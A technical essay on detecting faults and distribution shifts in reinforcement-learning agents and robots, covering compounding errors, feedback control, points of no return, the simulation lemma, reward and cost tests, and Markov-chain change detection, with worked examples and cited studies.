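J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

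where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, the extra cost for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 is at most 3. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The two values of ε may also differ, since copying an expert across all the states a clumsy learner gets into is harder than copying the expert's own tidy runs.

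The expert in DAgger only labels training data, unlike a person who takes the controls when an alarm goes off. A reinforcement-learning agent trains on states it reaches itself, so in clean runs it has some of the protection that DAgger provides. A fault removes that protection because it exposes the agent to dynamics or sensor readings it never trained with.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which the quadratic cost doesn't arise. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert, the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 5 and u = 1, the extra cost in the earlier example is at most 5 instead of 100. They also found that plain copying did very well on the standard imitation benchmarks, where the expert's behaviour is simple enough for a network to reproduce, and concluded that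 those benchmarks were too easy to show the problem.

The ratio C also limits a per-input detector. If a detector flags 1% of the states an expert visits, it flags at most C% of those the learner visits, which is 5% here. Only a large C allows a high detection rate, and C is infinite when the learner reaches states the expert never visited. A per-input detector therefore has the best chance of catching errors that compound and take the learner furthest into unfamiliar states. A modest drift into rare but known states does less harm and is much harder to detect.

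A detector calibrated on an expert's recordings can also raise many more alarms when it runs on the learner, even if the environment hasn't changed. At ε = 0.01, the learner has slipped at least once by step 51 with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. An alarm rate of 1% on the expert's states could therefore reach about 40% for the learner at that step.

Errors can also compound while the inputs still resemble the training data. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light by copying a human driver. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the car learns to repeat its previous action. After one mistaken touch of the brake, it keeps braking. Cars are often stationary in recordings of city driving, so a detector that scores only the current camera image has little to flag unless the car stops somewhere odd.

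### How feedback can hide a fault

Suppose a drone has to hover over a fixed point. Let x(t) be its distance from the point, u(t) the distance its motors move it in one step, w(t) random gusts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and d the distance that a steady wind carries it in each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d + w(t).

In clean runs d = 0. The drone uses integral control, a standard engineering method in which the controller keeps a running total z of past errors and pushes against it:

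u(t) = −0.7 x(t) − 0.1 z(t), with z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t).

The first term corrects the current error, and the second corrects errors that persist. Now let the steady wind begin to blow, and define z̃ = z − 10d. Substituting this into the equations gives

x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) − 0.1 z̃(t) + w(t), with z̃(t+1) = z̃(t) + x(t).

The wind d cancels out, leaving the equations of a clean run with z̃ in place of z. The system is stable, so the effect of its starting point dies away, and the drone's position settles into exactly the distribution it had before the wind. Its action becomes u = −0.7x − 0.1z̃ − d, which is the clean action shifted by −d, so the drone now leans into the wind all the time.

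The average position t steps after the wind begins is (10/3)(0.8ᵗ − 0.5ᵗ)d. It peaks at 1.3d after two steps and falls to 0.04d after twenty. With d = 1 and a threshold that gives 1% false alarms per step, a per-input detector on the position flags 8% of runs at the peak. Over the whole transition, the wind adds an average of about a third of an alarm per run. Afterwards the alarm rate returns to 1% per step.

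The effect of the wind depends heavily on which quantity the detector scores. The table gives the long-run figures for d = 1, with each threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate per step.

| Quantity scored | Standard deviation in clean runs | Shift caused by the wind | Alarm rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 1.11 | 0 | 1% |
| Action u | 0.78 | −1 | 10% |
| Prediction error x(t+1) − x(t) − u(t) | 1 | +1 | 6% |
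| Controller's running total z | 2.94 | +10 | 80% |

A sequence detector that scores only positions does no better than the per-input detector, because the whole sequence of positions has the same distribution as in a clean run. Averaging over steps helps if the detector sees the actions. The average action over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the wind shifts it by ten standard deviations. The controller's running total reveals the fault in most single steps, but a detector can score it only with access to the controller's internals. Müller and colleagues call this the white-box setting and note that a robot's manufacturer may refuse such access to protect trade secrets.

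This example needs a controller with memory. For the drone's average position to stay constant, its average action must cancel the wind. If the action depends only on the current position, the average action can't change unless the distribution of positions changes too. With u = −0.7x alone, the drone settles 1.43d from its target, and the detector on positions flags 11% of steps when d = 1. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* found that scoring the action as well improved AUROC by only 0.01, and attributes this to its policies responding almost deterministically to the current state. Prashant and colleagues leave the action out of their detector for the same reason, but that reason doesn't apply to a controller with memory like the drone's.

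A slowly rising wind is even harder to detect from positions. If d grows by 0.001 per step, the running total always lags slightly behind the wind, and the drone stays 0.01 off target. Even after 1,000 steps, when the wind has reached the strength in the table, that offset is about a hundredth of the normal spread.

It is debatable whether the missing alarm counts as a failure, since the drone still holds its position. But if its motors can move it at most 3 per step, a wind of 1 uses a third of that capacity, and a wind above 3 would blow it away. An operator can tell from the position whether the drone is holding, but has to look at the actions to see how much capacity is left.

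### How feedback can amplify a fault

The opposite happens when the controller's corrections make matters worse. Take the drone with u = −0.7x and no steady wind. In clean runs x(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + w(t), so each step removes 70% of the error, and the standard deviation of the position is 1.05. Suppose a fault makes the motors respond three times as strongly as they should. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + 3u(t) + w(t) = −1.1 x(t) + w(t).

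Every correction now overshoots, leaving the drone on the other side of the target and 10% further away than before. The standard deviation of its position grows to 5.9 after 10 steps and 16 after 20. A detector that checks each position separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate per step, has a 65% chance of raising an alarm at step 10 and an 87% chance at step 20. It doesn't need the action or any history, because the feedback has turned a fault in the dynamics into a clearly unfamiliar position.

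If the motors lose half their strength instead, feedback still mostly works. The standard deviation of the position rises only to 1.32, and the detector flags 4% of steps. The same controller can therefore compensate for one motor fault and amplify the effects of another.

In a richer environment, amplification also creates new hazards. Müller and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, damage the robot and block its way, so the robot's own actions turn one small change into several larger ones.

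### The argument for a separate theory

Müller and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection (AD) in reinforcement learning needs its own problems and definitions. They argue that most earlier work consists of "traditional AD problems in disguise", in which the agent only supplies the data. One paper they criticize is *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which defines abnormal states as those beyond the scope of the policy and computes a Mahalanobis score on the agent's network features for each observation separately. Its Atari tests used random noise, adversarial perturbations and observations from other environments as anomalies. Müller and colleagues object that these are image-recognition problems, which a good vision model could probably solve without any information about the agent. They raise the same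 objection to a test that flipped the agent's observations upside down.

They are somewhat less critical of Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, which include added noise, features set to zero and readings multiplied by a constant. But they point out that detecting such faults may not be worthwhile, because a developer can anticipate them and train the policy to tolerate them. They want anomalies that arise within the environment and that nobody could list in advance, such as road workers who appear only after deployment, or conditions that drift during an episode.

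Their formal definition assigns each situation a hidden context c, which determines the states that can occur and the dynamics. Contexts are either normal or anomalous, and a detector has to find a score p such that

p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′.

This amounts to an AUROC of 1 over contexts. The definition doesn't depend on the policy, so retraining the agent never turns a normal context into an anomalous one. A detector fitted to visited states lacks this property, as the corridor robot showed. The definition also assumes that the detector can identify the context from its data. That assumption fails for the drone under integral control if the data are only positions, because calm air and steady wind eventually produce the same positions. It holds if the data also include the drone's actions.

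They also worry that methods for making agents more robust may work against detection. A driving policy that learns to ignore the landscape will cope better with new roads, but it will also ignore a forest fire beside the motorway. They suggest that the agent should keep acting sensibly in new conditions while a detector still reports them. In the drone example, a better controller worsens a detector that monitors positions but does not worsen one that monitors prediction errors.

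The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it can't show how much worse per-input detectors do on the harder problems it recommends. Its criticism of the existing tests is still persuasive. If noise and foreign images are visible in a single frame, a high score on those tests is evidence about image recognition but little evidence that the method transfers to control.

A good argument for per-input detectors is that operators want an alarm before the agent does something harmful, and an agent usually does harm in states where its policy has no useful experience. If every dangerous fault eventually drives the agent into such states, detecting unfamiliar states is enough, whatever the cause. The policy would then be able to handle all other faults, and alarms about them would only annoy the operator. The amplified motor fault does drive the agent into unfamiliar states. So does the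 stuck actuator in the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, which their density score on single states detected better than any other method did.

This reply also points to a weakness of transition detectors. If someone carries the drone to a distant spot and lets go, each later step may obey the usual dynamics, so a transition detector whose model generalizes that far would find no error, even though a detector on positions would flag the first step.

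But the reply assumes that faults lead to unfamiliar states before they do harm, and no property of the detector can guarantee that. The car that keeps braking does harm in a familiar state, and the drone in a rising wind stays in familiar states until its motors reach their limit. Even when a fault does lead to unfamiliar states, the detector judges familiarity relative to the data the builder chose. If that data is a replay buffer full of early crashes, the detector may accept the states that the operator most wants flagged.

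## What theory says about errors that appear late

When a detector flags an image, the operator can still discard the classifier's answer. In sequential control, an agent's bad action may do no harm for many steps and then ruin the episode, so an alarm can be correct but useless because it comes after the last chance to prevent the damage.

### The point of no return

Four moments matter in a run that fails: when the fault begins, when the inputs become unusual, when the run passes the point of no return, and when the loss appears. The point of no return is the last step at which an available response, such as braking or handing control to a person, can still prevent the loss. An alarm triggered by unusual inputs helps only if they appear early enough to leave time for that response.

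Unfamiliar inputs often appear only after recovery has become impossible. For example, the drone in a slowly rising wind, described earlier, drifts into unfamiliar places only after it can no longer return.

A hypothetical delivery robot shows how this affects a detector's measured performance. The robot starts 10 metres from the top of a staircase, where it has to stop, and drives towards it at 1 metre per second. Each time step lasts a tenth of a second. Braking from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres. With good brakes, a is 1 m/s² and the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop, so its policy starts braking 0.6 metres from the edge. At step 20, a fault reduces a to 0.4 m/s², which raises the stopping distance to 1.25 metres.

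| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | The brakes weaken |
| 77 | Last step at which an alarm gives an operator one second to react |
| 87 | Last step at which braking can still stop the robot |
| 94 | The policy starts to brake |
| 97 | The detector raises its first alarm |
| 101 | The robot goes over the edge |

Suppose the detector scores position and speed together. Up to step 96, its scores have the same distribution as clean scores. By step 97 the robot is a third faster than it should be at that distance from the edge, and from then on every score is higher than any clean score. If the log runs to step 500, with the robot lying on the stairs, it contains 480 faulty steps. The first 76 score higher than a clean step half the time, and the other 404 always do, so the AUROC is (76 × 0.5 + 404)/480, or 0.92. An AUROC based on the highest score in each episode would be 1.

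The alarm still comes ten steps after the point of no return, and the detection delay is 77 steps. The per-step AUROC is 0.92, but it would be 0.53 if the log ended when the robot fell. The score is high mostly because the detector recognises a robot that is already lying on a staircase.

A transition detector would do little better here. Weak brakes do not change any transition until the policy uses them, so the first prediction error appears at step 95. Detection is late in this example because the policy did not brake earlier, not because the detector scores one observation at a time. A light tap on the brakes at step 30 would have given a transition detector plenty of warning.

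### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much a small change in the dynamics can cost. It uses the discounted value of a policy, which is the expected sum of its rewards when a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

The lemma goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which examines how accurately an agent must learn its environment to plan well in it. The paper requires every estimated transition probability to be within a tolerance α of its true value. To keep the error in value below a fixed limit, α must shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the number of states and the square of the planning horizon.

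The version in common use today measures the change in total variation instead, so the number of states drops out. Suppose that in every state the next-state distributions under the old and new dynamics, with the policy choosing the action, differ by at most ε in total variation. If the rewards are unchanged, then

|V_old − V_new| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) state the condition in the L1 norm, which sums the absolute differences between probabilities. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator.

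The proof uses the fact that the values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Sending a share ε of the probability to the wrong next state therefore lowers the expected return by at most γε/(1 − γ). The same loss can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most γε/(1 − γ)². This bound grows with the square of the horizon, as in the compounding-error bound of Ross and Bagnell, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the episode length.

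For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or 99 out of a possible 100. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so no detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect this change from a single transition more than 2% of the time. Longer observation helps, but every detector is still limited by how much the distributions of whole n-step runs differ. From the same starting state, they differ by at most 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100.

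**How loose the bound is.** The usual proof allows the dynamics to misplace a new 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two processes still share, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

|V_old − V_new| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 49.7 in the example. No smaller bound is possible, and their proof of this uses an environment with a point of no return. An agent in state 1 earns a reward of 1 at every step, and in state 2 it earns nothing and can never leave. Under the old dynamics it stays in state 1 forever. Under the new dynamics it slips into state 2 with a probability of 1% per step, and its value falls from 100 to 50.3.

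A per-input detector would flag state 2 immediately, since clean runs never reach it, but by then recovery is impossible. Every observation and transition before the slip is normal, so a more sensitive detector wouldn't help.

This is the worst case, and most small changes do much less harm. If the agent had a 50% chance of leaving state 2 at each step, the same 1% slip would reduce its value by only 1.9. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma that averages the change over the states the policy visits, with a constant twice as large. In that version, ice on a road the car never takes does not affect the bound.

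Total variation is also a poor measure of physical change. For the drone with random gusts of standard deviation 1, a steady wind of 0.025 per step changes the dynamics by ε = 0.01, but a drone that corrects 70% of its error at each step settles only 0.04 from its target. In a simulator without randomness, a tiny increase in gravity shifts the next state slightly, so the two distributions don't overlap, ε is 1, and the bound is vacuous. The lemma therefore shows that a barely detectable change *can* be disastrous, but it gives no reason to expect disaster from a particular fault.

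### Novelty and harm

A drone flying past freshly painted walls receives unfamiliar images but may fly as well as before. A car that keeps braking after a mistaken touch of the pedal fails while its camera images look ordinary. Even a perfect novelty detector would raise an unnecessary alarm for the drone and miss the car's failure.

Suppose 20% of a robot's episodes contain something new, and the policy succeeds in 90% of those. Another 1% of all episodes fail in familiar conditions. A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in 20% of episodes, but only one alarm in ten would precede a failure. It would also miss a third of all failures.

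Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, examined this gap on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope. They changed the conditions in some runs, for example by altering the size of the blocks, and checked whether failures in unchanged conditions scored higher than successes in changed ones. One existing method they tested measures how far the current observation's features lie from clusters of features from successful runs. Used as an alarm, it flagged 76% of the runs that went on to succeed.

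Their own per-observation novelty score did better on this comparison, with failures in unchanged conditions scoring clearly higher on average than successes in changed ones. It uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on familiar data. The score is the imitation error, which grows on unfamiliar data. A per-input novelty score can therefore carry information about harm, especially when it uses the policy's own features, as this one does. But a run that fails in unchanged conditions can still produce unusual observations, such as a dropped block, so not all of these failures involved only familiar observations.

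### Detecting a fall in reward

If harm is what matters, a detector could monitor the reward directly. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that has finished training. Rewards within an episode are correlated, and their spread varies from step to step, but separate episodes are independent. They therefore treat an episode of T rewards as one vector X and estimate its covariance matrix Σ from recorded clean episodes. The test statistic is a weighted sum,

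s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where 1 is a vector of ones, and an unusually low s triggers an alarm. If the rewards are Gaussian and the fault lowers all of them by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more.

Two uncorrelated rewards with variances 1 and 100 illustrate the gain. A fault that lowers each by 1 lowers their plain sum by 2, which is about 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum gives the noisier reward a hundredth of the other's weight, and the same fault lowers that sum by about one standard deviation.

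The method sets its threshold by repeatedly drawing whole recorded episodes at random, stringing them together and running the test on the result, which keeps the correlations within episodes intact. On three simulated tasks, Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the measured false alarm rates were close to the target of 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for the agent's motor effort increased, the new tests always detected the change, usually within a few episodes. On Pendulum, a test on the mean reward missed it even when the penalty had tripled.

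A reward test can also detect faults that a per-input detector on positions misses. The drone that leans into a steady wind hovers where it should but uses more motor power. If its reward function penalizes power use, the reward falls.

A test that monitors reward cannot detect an error before the loss appears, which at the staircase is step 101. The method suits slow deterioration, where each episode loses a little reward and the operator can repair the robot between episodes. Many deployed robots receive no reward signal, because the reward existed only in the training simulator. The tests also need reference data. The main experiments used between 3,000 and 10,000 clean episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah.

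The weighted sum does not always measure harm either. With a shorter pendulum, some heavily weighted rewards fell while the average reward rose, and the test still raised alarms. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage, because the test can reveal a change before it does damage. In such cases, though, the test is detecting novelty in the rewards, with the usual risk that the novelty is harmless. With a longer pendulum the opposite happened. The heavily weighted rewards rose slightly, so the weighted sum did poorly. Greenberg and Mannor recommend running several tests in parallel.

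### Counting a shift only when it costs something

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a new set of environments as out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1. For a drone, for example, new wall colours count only if they make it fly worse.

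They first train the policy with a method that also yields an upper bound C̄ on its expected cost in training conditions. The bound is valid with a chosen probability, 99% in their experiments. The robot then runs n episodes in the new setting and measures the average cost C′. If the new setting were no worse than training, the probability of an average cost at least this high would be at most

exp(−2n · (C′ − C̄)²) when C′ > C̄.

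A robot arm learned to grasp mugs with C̄ = 0.1, where a failed grasp has a cost of 1 and a successful one has a cost of 0. If every grasp of a new object fails, two trials are enough to bring this probability below 5%. It takes 10 trials if half fail and 150 if a fifth fail. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detector raised an alarm after four trials in simulation and three on a real arm.

In tests on a drone avoiding obstacles, the cost-based detector did about as well on shifts that made flying harder as two detectors from image classification, one of them the maximum softmax probability. The image-classification detectors also raised alarms on shifts that did not affect the drone's performance, while the cost-based detector did not.

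The detector has three possible outputs: worse than training, no worse than training, and unknown. One version bounds the rate of wrong answers in both directions. This is consistent with the earlier point that clean data cannot guarantee a detection rate, because the data here include costs from the new setting, and a missed shift doesn't count as an error if the output is "unknown". In the drone experiments, "unknown" was common when the new setting was only slightly worse.

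A similar but stronger objection than the one to reward tests applies to this method, because an episode's cost is known only when it ends and the detector needs several high-cost episodes before it raises an alarm. Dropping three bowls is an acceptable way to learn that an arm can't handle them, but a robot that falls downstairs may not be available for a second trial. The method can help an operator decide whether to keep using a robot in a particular building, but it can't prevent a failure in the current run.

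### Recognising states with no way back

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) address irreversibility directly. They call a state irreversible if the agent can't return from it to the states where episodes begin, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. Their agent learns to avoid such states during training and asks a person to reset the environment when it seems to have entered one.

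The agent learns from human labels of which states are reversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first irreversible state of a run by binary search. For a run of 500 steps, this takes about nine questions instead of 500. In a maze with trenches, the method used about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. A classifier trained on these labels estimates whether the current state is reversible, and the agent asks for help when the estimate falls below 0.5. On two robot-arm tasks, the agent asked for about 80 and 124 resets, roughly one every 25,000 steps.

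The classifier scores one state at a time, just like a per-input novelty detector, but it learns from labels what the states mean for the task. Its main limitation as a safety alarm is that it triggers a request for help only after it classifies the agent as stuck. This works well in training, when someone can pick the object up again, but it does not prevent irreversible damage. The method also needs thousands of labels. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, which would greatly delay the next request for help.

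A fault can also move the true boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states away from the one the classifier learned. With good brakes, the robot at the staircase can recover as long as its stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the edge. A perfect classifier trained on the robot with good brakes would rate the robot with weak brakes as recoverable until step 95, although it could not have stopped in time after step 87.

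### Predicting failure

Recent work on robots tries to predict failure. Römer and colleagues define the target as a situation in which the policy won't complete its task if left to run. Such a situation can begin before the point of no return. The robot with weak brakes is heading for failure from step 20, but an operator can save it until step 87, so a useful alarm has to come between those steps.

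The predictor combines the novelty score with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. It sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums are too high, so a strange observation does not trigger an alarm if the policy remains confident. The thresholds come from successful runs only, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The predictor raised an alarm in 91% of runs that later failed, but also in 35% of successful runs. The average alarm came 30% of the way through the maximum episode length. A stricter threshold flagged only 16% of successful runs, but it also caught fewer failures (72%) and raised its alarms later, at 47% of the maximum length on average.

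A novelty score from a single time step flagged most successful runs. Adding up the score over the whole episode, as an earlier monitor does, improved accuracy but delayed the alarms, and Römer and colleagues found that the summed score mostly recognised failed runs by their greater length. They therefore propose an accuracy measure that gives less credit to later alarms. This improves on plain accuracy and AUROC, but it measures lateness against the length of the episode, so an alarm at 30% of the episode can get credit even if the robot dropped the cup at 20%.

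*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gets closer by counting a detection as early only if it comes no later than the recorded time of failure. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method sets targets for both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures it doesn't catch early. Unlike methods calibrated only on successes, it needs recordings of failed runs with the time of each failure. The recorded time is also later than the point of no return whenever the failure becomes inevitable before it becomes visible.

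In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a network estimates the probability that the run will succeed, and the robot stops when the estimate falls too low for the current stage of the task. This is closer to what an operator wants than detecting novelty or falling reward, since the estimate can drop long before the loss appears.

However, a failure predictor learned from past runs may be wrong in conditions unlike those runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies this problem for predictors that use a robot model's internal activations, and changes both the training and the calibration data to make them more reliable after conditions shift. Novelty detectors were meant to address this weakness, and an alarm would be useful when the predictor assigns a high probability to success in a situation unlike any in its training data.

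Römer and colleagues require both signals before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms from harmless novelty but misses a failure if the policy is confidently wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high. When Römer and colleagues tried that rule with their own scores and their most sensitive thresholds, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

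## What theory says about one observation and a change in dynamics

Detectors for image classifiers rely on each input containing evidence of a shift. When a fault changes the dynamics, a single observation may contain no such evidence, and then a per-input detector can do no better than chance.

The proof is short. Let P be the distribution of single observations in clean runs and Q their distribution under the fault. A per-input detector with score S and threshold λ raises an alarm whenever the observation falls in the set

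A_λ = {x : S(x) ≥ λ}.

Its false-alarm rate per step is P(A_λ), and its detection rate per step is Q(A_λ). If the fault leaves the distribution of single observations unchanged, then P = Q and

Q(A_λ) = P(A_λ) for every λ.

A detector that flags 1% of clean steps also flags 1% of faulty steps, and its AUROC is 0.5. This holds for any score S that depends only on the current observation, so a bigger network, more clean data or even exact knowledge of the fault would not help.

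If the total variation distance between P and Q is δ, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ at any threshold. The AUROC is therefore at most 1/2 + δ − δ²/2, which is 0.595 for δ = 0.1.

### A two-state chain

Suppose a system is always in state A or state B, and the detector observes the state directly. In training, the system stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. After a fault, that probability is only 0.1. Every run starts in A or B with equal probability, and the probability of staying is the same in both states, so the state is A with probability 0.5 at every step, with or without the fault. A score computed from a single state therefore can't detect the fault better than chance.

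Pairs of consecutive states give the fault away quickly. A switch is nine times as likely under the fault as in a clean run, so each switch multiplies the odds in favour of the fault by 9, and each stay divides them by 9. Statisticians often measure such evidence by the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. A switch adds ln 9 = 2.20 nats and a stay subtracts the same amount, so under the fault the average transition adds

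0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats.

Reaching odds of 100 to 1, or 4.61 nats, takes about three transitions. These odds measure the evidence alone and don't account for how common the fault is. If only one run in a hundred has the fault, then after three switches in a row (729 to 1) the fault is 88% likely.

A simple counter can detect a fault whose start time is unknown. It goes up by 1 at each switch and down by 1 at each stay, never falls below 0, and raises an alarm at 3. If the counter is at 0 when the fault begins, the alarm comes after 3.6 transitions on average. Clean runs produce one false alarm every 1,020 transitions on average. Raising the threshold to 4 lengthens the average delay to 4.8 transitions and makes false alarms about nine times rarer.

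The counter needs only rough values for both transition probabilities, and more general methods assume less. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses a two-state chain whose transition probabilities change as its example of dependent data. Its method relies on running stakes like those of the martingale tests described earlier. The proof does not require independent observations, and the example specifies in advance only a range that contains the clean transition probabilities.

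The result for single observations covers the alarm rate per step, but the rate per episode can still change. A detector that flags state B raises an alarm at half of all steps in both the clean and the faulty system. Over ten steps, however, it raises at least one alarm in 81% of clean runs and in practically all faulty ones, because the clean system stays in A throughout the other 19%. If training and deployment swap places, faulty runs are less likely to contain an alarm than clean ones. The fault changes how alarms cluster in time, and an operator who waits for the first alarm cannot know whether a fault will make one more or less likely.

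### When pairs are enough

If a detector can observe the full state of a Markov chain, pairs of consecutive states are enough in principle to detect any change in its dynamics, except in transitions from states the chain never visits. Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, point out that a test on the long-run distribution of single states is insufficient, because two different chains can share it. But two chains with the same distribution of consecutive pairs also have the same distribution π of single states, and dividing the probability of each pair (x, y) by π(x) gives the same transition probabilities for both.

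The detector compares a buffer of recent pairs with pairs recorded earlier and accumulates the differences over time. It doesn't require a model of the dynamics before or after the change. But it assumes that the influence of the chain's starting state fades at a steady rate, whatever that state is, an assumption that suits a machine that runs continuously better than a robot whose episodes end when it falls over.

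Many agents have a frozen policy that depends only on the current state. Their states form a Markov chain, so a transition detector gets enough information to detect any change in that chain. The exceptions are agents whose observations leave out part of the state, and faults in situations that the policy avoids.

### Pairs can fail too

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a sensor reports fair coin flips in training. After a fault, the first two bits are fair flips, and each later bit is the exclusive-or of the two before it. A run that starts 0, 1 continues 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on.

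| Window | Fair coin flips | Exclusive-or bits |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2 | The same |
| Two bits | All four patterns, each 1/4 | The same |
| Three bits | All eight patterns, each 1/8 | 000, 011, 101 and 110, each 1/4; the other four never occur |

The middle row holds throughout the run because the rule only reorders the four possible pairs. A detector that scores one transition at a time therefore fails here, as a per-input detector does. A detector that scores three bits at a time gains ln 2 = 0.69 nats from each triple and reaches odds of 128 to 1 after seven triples, or nine bits. If instead the exclusive-or rule holds in training and the fault produces coin flips, a single forbidden triple proves the fault, and one appears after two triples on average.

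The example extends to windows of any length k. If each bit is the exclusive-or of the k bits before it, every window of k bits has the same distribution as k fair coin flips, and only windows of at least k + 1 bits differ. So for any fixed window, some fault leaves the distribution of its contents unchanged. The memory a detector needs depends on the fault, which the builder usually doesn't know.

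Real sensors can come close to this. If noise values are correlated only when they are an even number of steps apart, consecutive values are independent, so consecutive pairs look like ordinary random noise of the same size. Nasvytis and colleagues tested a one-step prediction model on such noise, and it scored near chance in several settings.

None of this contradicts the result of Chen and colleagues, because a single bit is not the full state of the faulty sensor. The state is the last two bits, and a transition between two such states spans three bits. A system whose state is hidden behind incomplete observations is called a hidden Markov chain. Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study when an observer can tell which of two known chains produced a sequence of observations. The possible answers fall into three groups:

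- The two chains produce every observation sequence with the same probability. No detector can then tell them apart.
- The chains differ, and one long run is enough. The observer needs at most C · log(1/ε) observations for an error probability of ε, where C is a constant that can be worked out from the two chains.
- The chains differ, but no single run settles the matter, however long it lasts.

A change that affects only the starting state matters for agents that run in episodes. Suppose a fault raises the probability that a robot starts on the left side of a room from 50% to 60% and changes nothing else. The first observation gives slight evidence about the fault, and the rest of the episode gives none. An operator who records only the starting side of each episode could reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the fault after about 230 episodes.

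If two chains differ at all, some sequence of observations has a different probability under each, and the length needed is at most proportional to the number of hidden states. The exclusive-or fault is consistent with this bound, since it has four hidden states and shows up in sequences of three observations. The bound doesn't help in practice to choose a window length for a robot with continuous hidden variables. It also assumes that the builder knows the faulty chain, and a novelty detector has to work without knowing it.

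### Missing speeds and stale observations

Suppose a camera photographs a ball at a random moment of its fall from 2 metres. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's height after a fraction u of the fall time is 2(1 − u²) metres, whatever the strength of gravity. Doubling gravity shortens the fall from 0.64 to 0.45 seconds, but the photograph still has a 50% chance of showing the ball above 1.5 metres. Gravity changes only how fast the ball passes through the same heights, so no detector can identify the change from a single photograph.

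A second photograph taken a tenth of a second later shows whether gravity has doubled. A ball photographed at 1.5 metres will have fallen to 1.14 metres under normal gravity and to 0.96 metres under doubled gravity. If people throw the ball at different speeds instead of dropping it, two photographs give only its speed, which could be due to the throw, so a third is needed to measure the change in speed, which depends only on gravity.

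If the ball always starts from rest at the same height, one photograph and the time it was taken are enough to detect a change in gravity. After 0.3 seconds, the ball is at 1.56 metres under normal gravity and at 1.12 metres under doubled gravity. Many episodes begin in similar states, so a per-input detector with a separate threshold for each time step can detect some changes in dynamics that a detector with one threshold would miss. Separate thresholds lose this advantage when the starting conditions vary widely.

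One fault that Mittag and colleagues inject delays observations, replacing each one recorded after the fault begins with the state from up to ten steps earlier. Every observation is still a real state from a clean run, so they expect detectors that score single states to miss the fault. The best AUROC among their eight detectors on this fault was 0.70.

A memory of the observations alone would not help much either, because once the delay has begun, they form an ordinary clean sequence that arrives late. Apart from the jump at the onset, the delay shows up as a mismatch between observations and actions. For example, the record might show a lander firing its main engine while the next observation shows no braking.

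In that test, the delay affects the recording but not the policy's behaviour. A live policy would act on the stale observations, and feedback could make the fault much more visible. The hovering drone from earlier corrects 70% of its distance from the target at each step. If it acts on a position that is one step old, the standard deviation of its position rises from 1.05 to 1.73, and a per-input detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step flags 12% of steps. With a delay of two steps, corrections come so late that the drone swings further and further from its target.

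### Unfamiliar environments as partial observability

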